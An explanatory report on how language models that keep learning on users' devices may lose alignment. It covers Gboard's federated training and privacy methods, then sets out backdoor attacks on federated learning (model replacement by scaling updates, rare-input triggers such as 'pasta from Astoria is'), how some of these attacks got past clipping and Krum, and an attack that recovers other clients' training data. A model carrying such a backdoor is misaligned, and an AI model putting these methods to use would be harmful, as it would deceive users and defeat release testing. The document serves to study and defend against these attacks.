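# Keeping alignment intact when models keep learning on user devices

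## How a released model can keep learning on users' devices

On-device learning changes a model's weights using data from the user's phone, laptop or other device. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not learn this way. A developer trains the model in a data centre, tests it and releases it. The weights then stay fixed, so people use the same model that the developer tested. If the weights keep changing after release, the model on the device is no longer the one that was tested. The changes may make the model more useful to its owner, but they may also affect its alignment, meaning the values and limits that the developer trained into it, such as honesty and refusing harmful requests.

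### Weights and the training that sets them

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights are the numbers that the arithmetic multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. They are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training measures how badly the model predicts some text, moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a great many times.

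*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. The first, pre-training, uses an enormous body of books, websites and papers. The error at this stage is the average of −log P over all tokens in the text, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens with the lowest probabilities raise the average most. The pre-trained model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning addresses this with further training on a smaller set of data. The developer supplies instructions paired with good responses, and training makes those responses more probable.

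Alignment training is the last stage, and it relies on human judgments of the model's answers. In one common version, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model, limiting how much any single step can change it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use this second model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

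All of these stages change the same weights. A language model's refusals are stored in those weights, not in a separate file of rules. It declines to explain how to make a nerve agent because its weights make the opening words of a refusal very probable after that question. Its honesty also depends on its weights. If someone then trains the model further on a user's emails, the training error depends only on how well the model predicts emails, so it would not rise if the refusals disappeared. The refusals survive if this training happens to leave the relevant weights mostly unchanged. There is reason to doubt that it will, because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when training moves on to something new.

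A developer can put some protection outside the model. Apple, for example, uses language-specific guardrail models in addition to alignment training. Such a filter may still catch a harmful answer after the main model has changed, but it would do little if the main model had become less honest.

### LoRA adapters

Training takes much more memory than running a model, because the device must also hold intermediate results and a correction for every weight that it is training. Most attempts to train language models on phones therefore use a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation), a small set of added weights that changes while the original weights stay fixed. Most of a model's weights sit in large square or rectangular tables called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

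W′ = W + (α / r) × AB

Here A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and the number α scales the addition. The rank, r, is small. With d = 4096, W has 4096 × 4096 weights, or about 16.8 million. An adapter of rank 8 has 4096 × 8 = 32,768 weights in each of A and B, for a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. Because r is small, the product AB can express only a restricted set of changes to W.

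Keeping the adapter in a separate file has one clear advantage for alignment. Deleting the file restores exactly the model that the developer tested, so rollback (returning to an earlier saved version) is easy. However, the tool described in Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) can also merge an adapter into the original weights, and rollback then requires a saved copy. The fixed weights also offer no protection while the adapter is in use, because the model then computes with W′, and a refusal that depended on W may or may not survive the change.

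### Learning alone and learning together

In the simplest arrangement, each device trains its own adapter on its own data and sends nothing out, so each user ends up with a slightly different model that the developer has never seen.

*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the base model fixed and gives each user one LoRA adapter, which it updates period by period as new interactions arrive. Before each update, it compares the probabilities that the base model and the adapted model assign to each response in the user's new data. It then trains on the responses that the adapter has not yet learned to predict, provided the base model gives them a high enough probability to rule out gibberish. It stores the responses that the adapter still predicts badly after training and looks up relevant ones when answering. Kim and Kim tested the method on existing datasets, not on phones, using paper abstracts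 and product reviews from 100 users per task, split into five periods. Training on the selected responses did 8.0% better than training on everything. The selection rule checks only whether a text is new and well formed, not whether the developer would want the model to learn it.

Federated learning connects the devices. A server sends the current model to a number of clients, meaning the devices or organisations that take part. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the resulting update, the change in the weights, while the data stays where it is. The server then combines the updates into one new model, a step known as aggregation, and the next round begins. The standard rule, federated averaging, weights each client by how much data it has:

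w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

In this formula, wₖ is client k's weights after local training, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, n is the total number of examples across all clients in the round, and w is the new shared model. Averaging the clients' final weights gives the same result as averaging their updates, because all the clients started from the same model. The following example tracks a single weight that was 0.50 when the round began.

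| Client | Examples | Share of total | Weight after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The contributions add up to 0.53, which becomes the new value for everyone. A plain average of the three would have been about 0.62, because client 1, with the least data, moved the furthest. But the formula contains no check on what a client sends. If client 1 had returned 4.50 instead of 0.80, the new value would have been 0.90, even though client 1 holds only a tenth of the data.

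### Conversation, memory and weights

People often say that an assistant "learns" about them even when its weights have not changed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes three levels of continual learning, which means learning while a system is in use. Suppose a user asks for shorter answers. With in-context learning, the request stays in the text that the model reads during that conversation, and its effect ends with the conversation. With storage-based learning, the system saves a note outside the model and reads it again in later conversations. With parameter-based learning, the weights change, and the model gives shorter answers without a note.

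Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all three in the same way. A system has an internal state z, which may include the conversation so far, the stored notes and the weights. Its answer to an input x comes from a probability distribution that depends on both z and x. A test result from before release still describes a frozen system a year later because z never changes, but in the others z can change, so the same question can get a different answer a month later.

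What follows is mainly about parameter-based learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve the term for systems that adapt automatically and continuously, which excludes a user fine-tuning a model once. Much of the available evidence nevertheless comes from one-off fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat it as a guide to what continual learning might do, reasoning that many small updates give the same failures more chances to occur. That seems reasonable, but it is an inference. A long series of small updates might do less damage than one large update if something corrects the model along the way.

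Stored notes are easier to undo than changed weights, though removing them can take several steps. OpenAI advises users who want ChatGPT to forget something to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned it, and to check their files and connected apps. A user can find and remove each of these items, but a preference that training has spread over thousands of weights has no entry to delete. The commentary in Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* makes the same distinction, saying that learning through memory takes few resources and is easy to inspect and reverse, while routine weight updates require answers about privacy, forgetting, poisoning and rollback that few teams have.

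### What learns on devices in late 2026

The well-known chat assistants combine fixed weights with memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings for ChatGPT, one for details that a user has asked it to remember and one that lets it draw on past chats. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from those chats. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. None of this requires training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that recalling a name or reading an uploaded file doesn't change the weights. Hornstein's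 *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

Conversations can still change a model's weights, but more slowly. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* tells users that the company may use their chats and saved memories to improve its models if they leave a particular setting on. The developer does this training centrally, so it can test the result before anyone uses it. Praising the model in a chat doesn't immediately change its weights, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* considers fortunate for now. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

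Language models can run on a phone without being trained there. Apple now has two that run on its devices, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion, the larger of which uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. The company describes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then compression to fit the hardware, with no further training on the phone. It also says it does not train these models on users' private data or interactions. For a time, app developers could add their own LoRA adapters to Apple's earlier on-device model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, training an adapter required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor, and each finished adapter took up about 160 MB. In a developer forum thread titled *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a reply that appears to come from Apple's staff says the company stopped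 supporting adapters with version 27 of its operating systems.

Some products train on users' devices, but they are not general chat assistants. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has long used federated learning for the small language models that suggest the next word. *Hypnos brings continual learning to RISC-V edge devices* (Daws, 2026) reports on a system that learns on the chip itself and leaves the heavier training to a smart charger.

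For chat models, weight training on the user's own device exists as research and as tools that anyone can download. In December 2025, the digital currency company Tether released software that trains LoRA adapters on the graphics processors of ordinary phones. Training an adapter for a model with 1.7 billion weights, with eight passes over the data, took 13 hours on one phone processor (the Adreno 830), 61 hours on another (the Mali G715) and 45 minutes on a desktop RTX 4090 card. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source training system that runs inside a phone app. The system saves memory by moving idle parts of the model to disk, and it trains less often when the battery is under strain. The team used it for a campus health assistant that learns from one person's records of sleep, heart rate and activity without uploading them.

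Training models on real phones is still rare. Of the 13 earlier methods that Geng and colleagues surveyed, seven had run only in simulation, four on developer boards, Raspberry Pis or PCs, and two on phones. One of the two phone methods sends the user's data to a server for part of the work. Geng and colleagues' own system trains a model on one phone at a time, and they list federated fine-tuning as a later step.

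The hardware limits are loosening, though. *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cuts the peak memory for training a model of half a billion weights from 361 MB to 136 MB. *MobiEdit* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes individual facts in models of 3 billion weights on consumer phones. It estimates the right change from forward runs alone, avoiding the demanding backward pass of normal training, in which the device works out how each weight contributed to the error. This uses 15.8 times less energy than earlier editing methods.

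Researchers have mostly tested whether the trained model does its new job. Tether measured accuracy on biomedical questions, the preferences of an AI judge and similarity to a reference answer. Kim and Kim used ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a generated text shares with the one the user wrote. A model could score well on all these measures even if it had stopped refusing harmful requests. Apple's adapter instructions told developers to evaluate each adapter for safety, but when a phone trains its own adapter overnight, there may be no developer to check it before the user starts using it.

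Letting the weights change in this way brings four risks. The first is drift, in which the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developer trained and tested. This can happen without any ill intent. The second is poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the model by feeding it chosen data or sending the server chosen updates. The third is sycophancy, since a model that learns from its user's approval may start to flatter or agree with the user when it should correct them. The fourth is that people will be using untested models if each update takes effect as soon as the device finishes training.

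## Google's Gboard: a language model trained on phones

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, had more than a billion installs by 2019. While someone types, it suggests up to three next words above the keys. After "I love you", it might offer "and", "too" and "so much". These suggestions once came from a list of common word sequences. In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network to make them instead, using federated learning on users' phones. The network has 1.4 million weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and it takes up 1.4 MB.

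Google also trained such a model on its own servers for comparison, using text from people who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. But the snippets were short and came only from Google's own apps. The text on phones was a better sample of what people type, and federated learning let Google train on it without collecting it.

### One training round

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe the system behind this training. A phone qualifies only while it is charging, idle and connected to Wi-Fi or another unmetered network. For the 2018 model, it also needed at least 2 GB of memory and had to be in North America with Gboard set to US English. Android checks that the phone and the app are genuine, which makes it harder to join with a tampered device. A round then goes as follows:

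1. Phones that qualify contact the server. The server picks a few hundred of them and tells the rest when to try again. It picks about 130% of the number it needs, because 6% to 10% usually drop out and others are too slow.
2. The server sends each chosen phone the current model and a plan that specifies the computation.
3. The phone trains the model on text that Gboard has saved locally, about 400 sentences on average.
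4. The phone sends back its update.
5. The server adds up the updates in memory as they arrive, without saving any single one, and forms the weighted average described earlier. If too few phones report in time, it abandons the round.

Each round of training for the 2018 model required between 100 and 500 updates and took two or three minutes. The server shortened the training with a technique called momentum, which carried over some of the movement from earlier rounds when the server changed the weights. After 3,000 rounds over four or five days, the model had learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones.

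Hard and colleagues then compared three models by how often the first suggestion matched the word that the user typed.

| Where they measured it | Word-sequence list | Network trained on servers | Network trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text snippets on Google's servers | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Text saved on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |

The live figures are lower partly because they include times when someone opened the keyboard and typed nothing. The two networks did equally well on the server snippets, but the phone-trained one did better on real phone text, which suggests that the better data helped. The comparison isn't exact because the two training runs used different versions of the learning algorithm.

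### Why updates are sensitive

A model update can reveal the text it was trained on. Many language models have a separate row of input weights for each word. If the model uses different weights for its output, training changes an input row only when that word appears in the text, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user typed. The order of the words is harder to recover, but in *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered both words and sentences from Gboard's next-word model with high accuracy. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

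*TIGER* (2026) considers an attacker who runs the server, follows the rules, and studies the updates it receives. The paper treats this as a more realistic threat than a server that tampers with the model. Averaging the updates of many clients makes such an attack harder. Until recently, nobody taking part as an ordinary client had recovered exact sentences from an average.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, did this with language models of 160 million to 6 billion weights. Their attacker is a client that receives the shared model before and after a round. The difference between the two gives the average update, and subtracting the attacker's own contribution leaves the average of everyone else's. The attacker works out which words occurred and builds likely sentences from them, one word at a time. For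 each candidate sentence, it computes the update the sentence would have caused and checks whether that pattern is present in the average. It then subtracts the patterns of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the search.

In one test, four other clients had each trained on 32 short sentences from movie reviews. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and seven more passes found the other 49. In smaller tests on 32 short pieces of email, it recovered all of them. Recovery gets harder once the average covers more tokens than the model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Earlier attacks recovered no sentences exactly beyond that point, while this one recovered up to 80.2%.

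This attack would probably fail against Gboard. It works best on one type of model, which Gboard does not use, and recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text. The test above involved about 2,000 tokens, while a Gboard round of 500 phones with 400 short sentences each would involve several hundred thousand. The danger is greater when a few hospitals or companies fine-tune a larger model together.

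### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the updates but not any single update. Suppose the updates from phones A, B and C would change one weight by 3, −1 and 4. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number kept secret from the server. One phone in the pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 15.

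| Phone | True change | Random masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +20 +7 | 30 |
| B | −1 | −20 +15 | −6 |
| C | 4 | −7 −15 | −18 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server sees 30, −6 and −18. It can't learn anything useful about any one phone from these numbers, but their sum is correct because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In the real protocol, the phones use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. A masked number is then equally likely to take any value, whatever the true change was.

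If C lost its connection before sending anything, its masks would remain in the numbers from A and B and make the sum wrong. The phones therefore exchange backup secrets at the start, and the phones still connected at the end reveal enough of these secrets for the server to remove the leftover masks.

The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, so Bonawitz and colleagues ran the protocol in groups of up to a few hundred phones and added the group sums together outside the protocol. Google used the method sparingly at first. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty Gboard models. Only two, one for US English and one for the Spanish of Spain, used secure aggregation, and training was notably slower with it.

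Secure aggregation also has two drawbacks. It stops the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of poisoning, and it doesn't protect against attacks that extract information from the sum of the updates alone, such as the one by Shrikanth and colleagues.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy deals with the second problem by limiting how much any one person's data can change the result of training. Gboard's version has two steps. First, each phone clips its update, which means shrinking it if it is too large:

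Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Here Δ is the update, C is the limit and ‖Δ‖ is the update's size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an update changes two weights by 6 and 8, its size is 10. With a limit of 5, the phone halves both changes to 3 and 4.

The server then adds random noise to the sum of the updates. The noise has a standard deviation (typical size) of z × C, where z is a number that Google chooses. For the British English model, C was 5 and z was 7, so the standard deviation was 35. Dividing by the 6,500 phones in a round reduces this to about 0.005 for each weight. One phone can move the whole average by at most 5 / 6,500, or about 0.0008. The noise therefore hides any one phone's contribution, while a pattern that thousands of phones share remains detectable. Averaging over more phones leaves less noise, which is why Gboard's rounds grew from a few hundred phones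 to 6,500.

Both steps are necessary. When Shrikanth and colleagues tested their attack against clipping alone, the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. With noise, it recovered none, even at the lowest noise level they tried.

The privacy guarantee also depends on how often a phone takes part, since each round it joins reveals a little more about its data. Google put a timer on each phone to keep it from rejoining for two to six days. In the US English model trained with secure aggregation, no phone took part more than twice.

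The formal guarantee compares two training runs that differ only in whether one phone's data is included:

P(result with the phone) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the phone) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. For seven models that rank possible words as people type, Xu and colleagues report ε between 5.13 and 9.56, with δ at one in ten billion. These limits are loose, since even with ε = 5.13, including one phone's data could make some result up to 169 times more likely. But the formula covers the worst case, and actual leakage is probably much smaller.

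Google usually reports a related measure called zCDP, for which lower is also stricter. Its next-word models scored between 0.25 and 1.86, while the US Census Bureau has used a figure above 2.6. The privacy guarantee had little effect on users. The US English model that scored 0.25 was 0.15% more accurate than the model it replaced, which had no such guarantee, though people chose its suggestions 0.30% less often. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that learned from user data used federated learning with differential privacy.

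### Training moves off the phone

In this design, users still had to trust Google's server to add the noise. Google's newest system removes much of that need, but it also moves the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones now encrypt training data and upload it. The training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the permitted programs appear in a public log, and only those programs can get the key to its data. Outsiders can read the programs and confirm that they add the noise. The protection still depends on the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

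Google still calls this federated learning, a term it redefined in 2024 based on users' control of their data rather than where the computation happens. But the phone does none of the training, so this is no longer on-device learning in the usual sense.

The new system reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point over 38 days. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. It also prevents a phone from sending a made-up update, although a phone could still upload made-up text.

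### Testing before release

Google's checks start before any training. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, the server accepts a training plan only if other engineers have reviewed its code and its tests pass in simulation. The plan must also stay within limits on memory and other resources, and work with every software version it claims to support. These checks cover the training program, since nobody yet knows what the model will learn.

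While training continues, users keep getting suggestions from the old model. Google sends the new one to phones that measure its accuracy on text it has not trained on and report only the scores. These scores can reveal a failed run early. When Xu and colleagues tried a form of clipping that adjusts its own limit, their German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

The last step is a live A/B test, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. Google measures how fast people type, how often they accept a suggestion and how often they correct a word. In a test of an English model from the new system, each group had 3.5 million phones. The best new model did about as well as the one in production. Its zCDP score was 0.215 instead of 0.641, and it took three weeks to train instead of two months.

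Only the earlier tests are strictly a release gate, meaning a test that a changed model must pass before anyone uses it. The live comparison gives the model to millions of people, but Google can end it and return everyone to the old model. Google also makes the final decision to release. Since 2023, its policy has required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model. Federated learning is on by default, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. Users can turn it off, but they have no say in which model Google releases.

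### Apple's federated tuning and personal models

Apple started from a different problem, which was finding the best settings for adapting speech recognition to each user's vocabulary. The device does this by building a language model from data that Apple cannot see. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's server sends several possible settings to devices whose owners have opted in. Each device builds a version of its speech recogniser with each setting, tests each version on its own data and returns the accuracy scores. The server combines the scores from many devices to choose the next settings to try.

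In federated learning, most of the learning happens on the devices and the server combines the results, whereas in Apple's federated tuning, the server does the learning and learns only a small number of settings. A few scores reveal much less about a user than an update with millions of numbers. Apple later added federated learning to the same system, with noise for differential privacy. Teams at Apple commonly run A/B tests before they release either kind of result to everyone.

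Apple's tuning produced a tested method for making personal models, but each personal model is different and Apple never sees it. Google faced the same difficulty when it tried fine-tuning its shared keyboard model on individual phones. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, found that a significant fraction of users benefited, but warned that the developer must make sure personalisation does not make things worse for others. An average score can hide such harm, because it may still rise if personalisation helps 95 people a little and ruins the keyboard for five.

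Google can test a federated model centrally before release because every phone receives the same finished weights. A model personalised on one phone can go into use without such a test. The developer can test the shared starting model and measure how well the method works on average, but neither test covers the model that a particular person ends up using.

The phone could test its updated model and keep the old one if the new one does worse, but the test requires correct answers. A keyboard can compare its guess with the word the user typed. Apple's devices had no correct transcripts of what people had said, so Apple had to use the speech recogniser's own confidence as a substitute. Testing a chat assistant would be even harder, because a user's next message does not show whether the last answer was honest.

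Gboard's next-word predictor only suggests a word or two and can't be asked for instructions or advice, so it has no refusals or values to lose. Gboard shows that a company can train one model on data from millions of phones and test it centrally, but it doesn't show whether a chat assistant would stay aligned under the same training. The models are also much smaller than Apple's on-device language models. Google had trained models of up to 10 million weights in its new system by September 2026, while the smaller of Apple's two has 3 billion.

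Gboard uses large language models for proofreading, but Google does not train them on phones because, as Xu and Zhang explain, this would strain the phones' computing power and connections. Instead, Google fine-tunes the proofreading model on artificial text. Small models trained with federated learning help pick out the examples that most resemble real typing.

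## The 2018 backdoor attack on federated learning and the dispute over its realism

Federated learning accepts updates from devices that the developer does not control. Someone who takes over a few of those devices can try to poison the shared model. An untargeted attack makes the model worse at everything, which people may eventually notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single client could plant a backdoor in a single round of training. Researchers have argued ever since about whether anyone could do this to a real system.

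### What the attacker controls and wants

The attacker in this study has taken over one or more phones, for example with malware. The attacker chooses the data on those phones and how they train, and can edit the resulting weights before sending them, but does not control the server or the other phones. The attack succeeds if the shared model stays as accurate as before on its normal task but gives the answer the attacker wants on inputs the attacker chose, preferably for many rounds afterwards.

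Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated two tasks. The first was sorting small photos into ten classes. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to mistake cars for birds if they were green, had racing stripes or were parked in front of a striped wall.

The second task, predicting the next word a user will type, was close to Gboard's. A model with 10 million weights was trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users. Each user was one client, and 100 of them took part in each round. The attacker picked the start of a sentence and the word the model should suggest next, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Anyone who typed those opening words would set off the backdoor, with no further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that even one suggested word might change what some users think of a person or a brand.

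### Model replacement

Training a hijacked phone on poisoned text has little effect on the shared model by itself, because the server averages the phone's update with many honest ones. In both tasks, the server added a hundredth of each client's update to the shared model. If a weight in that model is 0.50 and the backdoor requires 0.70, an attacker who sends the difference of 0.20 moves the weight by only 0.002, and honest updates soon cancel that change.

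The attacker therefore multiplies the difference by 100 and sends 20. The server divides this by 100, and the shared weight moves by the full 0.20. The same works for all the weights at once. If G is the current shared model and X is the attacker's version, the attacker sends 100 × (X − G), and the server computes:

G + (1/100) × 100 × (X − G) = X

The honest clients' updates also go into the sum, so the result is not exactly X. But late in training these updates mostly cancel out, because the model has already learned what the clients have in common and each update now moves it in a slightly different direction. The attacker has then replaced the shared model with their own, so the method is called model replacement. The attacker doesn't need the exact factor, since multiplying by somewhat less than 100 still produced a backdoor that usually worked.

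### How well and how long the backdoor held

After one malicious update in one round, the shared model gave the attacker's answer on the targeted inputs almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on everything else did not change. The backdoor then faded as honest clients kept training. One of the weakest backdoors, which made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked more than 20 rounds later.

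Backdoors lasted longer when the trigger was rare. Embeddings, the rows of input weights for each word, make up 94% of the word model's weights. A word's row changes only when a client's text contains that word, so other clients seldom overwrite a backdoor whose trigger they rarely type. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to stay.

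An attacker with several phones gets more chances to take part in training. In the word task, controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight phones, was enough to make the backdoor work half the time on average over 100 rounds. An attacker who could only poison the phones' data needed 2.5% of the clients for a similar effect, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 400 clients, or 0.5%. In the photo task, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

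These results are a problem for a developer who relies on a release gate. Gboard's tests measure how well a new model predicts ordinary typing, and a backdoored model would pass unless the test text included the trigger. Even when Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoors at once, the model's normal accuracy fell by less than 1%. If the model keeps learning after release, the attacker also gets a new opportunity every time the server picks clients.

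### Limiting the size of an update

An obvious weakness of model replacement is that the malicious update is enormous. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested norm clipping, a defence that shrinks large updates and that Gboard also uses for privacy. With a limit of 0.30 in the example above, clipping would shrink the attacker's update from 20 to 0.30, and the shared weight would move by 0.003. The attacker would then need 67 malicious updates to reach 0.70, even if no honest client ever pushed the weight back.

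Sun and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker controlled one client in every round and wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a size below 2. Limiting updates to a size of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the weights, less than differential privacy normally requires, then weakened the backdoor considerably. The attack also became less effective when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of the clients.

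Clipping has worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats the experiment with Reddit comments. Three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping, and adding noise lowered this only slightly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping with noise, using 1,000 clients per round. Their attack still worked for some sentences when 5% of those clients were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop the attack made the model much worse at predicting words.

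### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Another approach, robust aggregation, replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't move very far. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one client can force an average, or any other fixed weighted sum, to any value if it knows what the others will send.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules, both of which treat each weight separately. Suppose seven clients want to change a weight by the following amounts, in thousandths:

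0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 88

The mean is 105 / 7 = 15, although six of the seven clients sent 5 or less. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, which is 3. The trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the values from each end, here 0 and 88, and averages the remaining five to get 17 / 5 = 3.4.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single weights. The server assumes a maximum number of malicious clients, f. For each of the n updates, it finds the n − f − 2 closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. It then keeps only the update with the lowest total.

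The seven numbers above can stand in for whole updates. With n = 7 and f = 1, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its four nearest neighbours. For a 3, these are the other 3, the 2, the 4 and the 5, so the total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The total for 88 is 28,395. Krum keeps a 3 because it has the lowest total. Krum's guarantee holds only if n is greater than 2f + 2, so the malicious clients must be a minority.

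Now suppose the seventh client is honest and sends 10 instead of 88, perhaps because its owner writes in a dialect that nobody else in the round uses.

| Rule | Seventh client sends 88 | Seventh client sends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 | 3.9 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Krum | 3 | 3 |

The mean takes some account of the dialect. The other three rules produce exactly the same result as they did for the attacker, because they depend only on how far an update lies from the rest, whatever the reason. Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. prove their guarantees assuming that all honest clients draw their data from the same source. People's phones don't satisfy this assumption, and learning from their differences is a major reason to use federated learning.

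Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that using the median lowered the accuracy of their word model from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. They also found that Krum could help an attacker. Krum keeps a single update, so if it selects a malicious one, that update becomes the whole of the next model, and the attacker doesn't need to multiply it.

Yin and colleagues also derived a limit on what any rule can achieve. For a class of problems simpler than neural networks, the error in the learned weights cannot be smaller than roughly:

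α / √n + 1 / √(nm)

In this formula, α is the share of malicious clients, n is now the number of examples each client has, and m is the number of clients. Adding clients shrinks only the second term. The first term, which is the harm from malicious clients, shrinks only if each client has more data, and a single phone usually has little.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied to Sun and colleagues with backdoors on inputs that honest clients almost never have, so few of these clients have examples that would correct the errors. In one test, which used a photo collection with no Southwest Airlines planes, the model learned to label such planes as trucks. In others, models misread 7s written in the style of old Swedish church records, or classed positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

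The attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. The strongest versions, in which the attacker controlled the training as well as the data, got past norm clipping, Krum and three other defences. An attacker who could change only the data got past clipping but usually failed against Krum. Heavier noise could stop the backdoor, but it also reduced the model's normal accuracy, and accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on planes in general.

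Wang and colleagues also tested how the defences affected honest clients. They gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. A variant called Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, accepted one of theirs only when several of these clients happened to be in the same round. In another test, an honest client had 588 correctly labelled photos of planes from WOW, an Icelandic airline. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, so the model did badly on WOW planes. A language assistant might similarly resist poisoning but never learn from speakers of a minority language.

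Wang and colleagues also prove that if tiny changes to an input can fool a network, as they can with most networks, then under mild conditions a small change to its weights can give it a backdoor. They show that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. These results make a universal practical test unlikely, though they don't rule out a good one for particular kinds of backdoor.

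### How many phones could an attacker control?

By 2021, many studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled 20% or more of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that this made no sense for a real product. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would have to control 250 million Android devices. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

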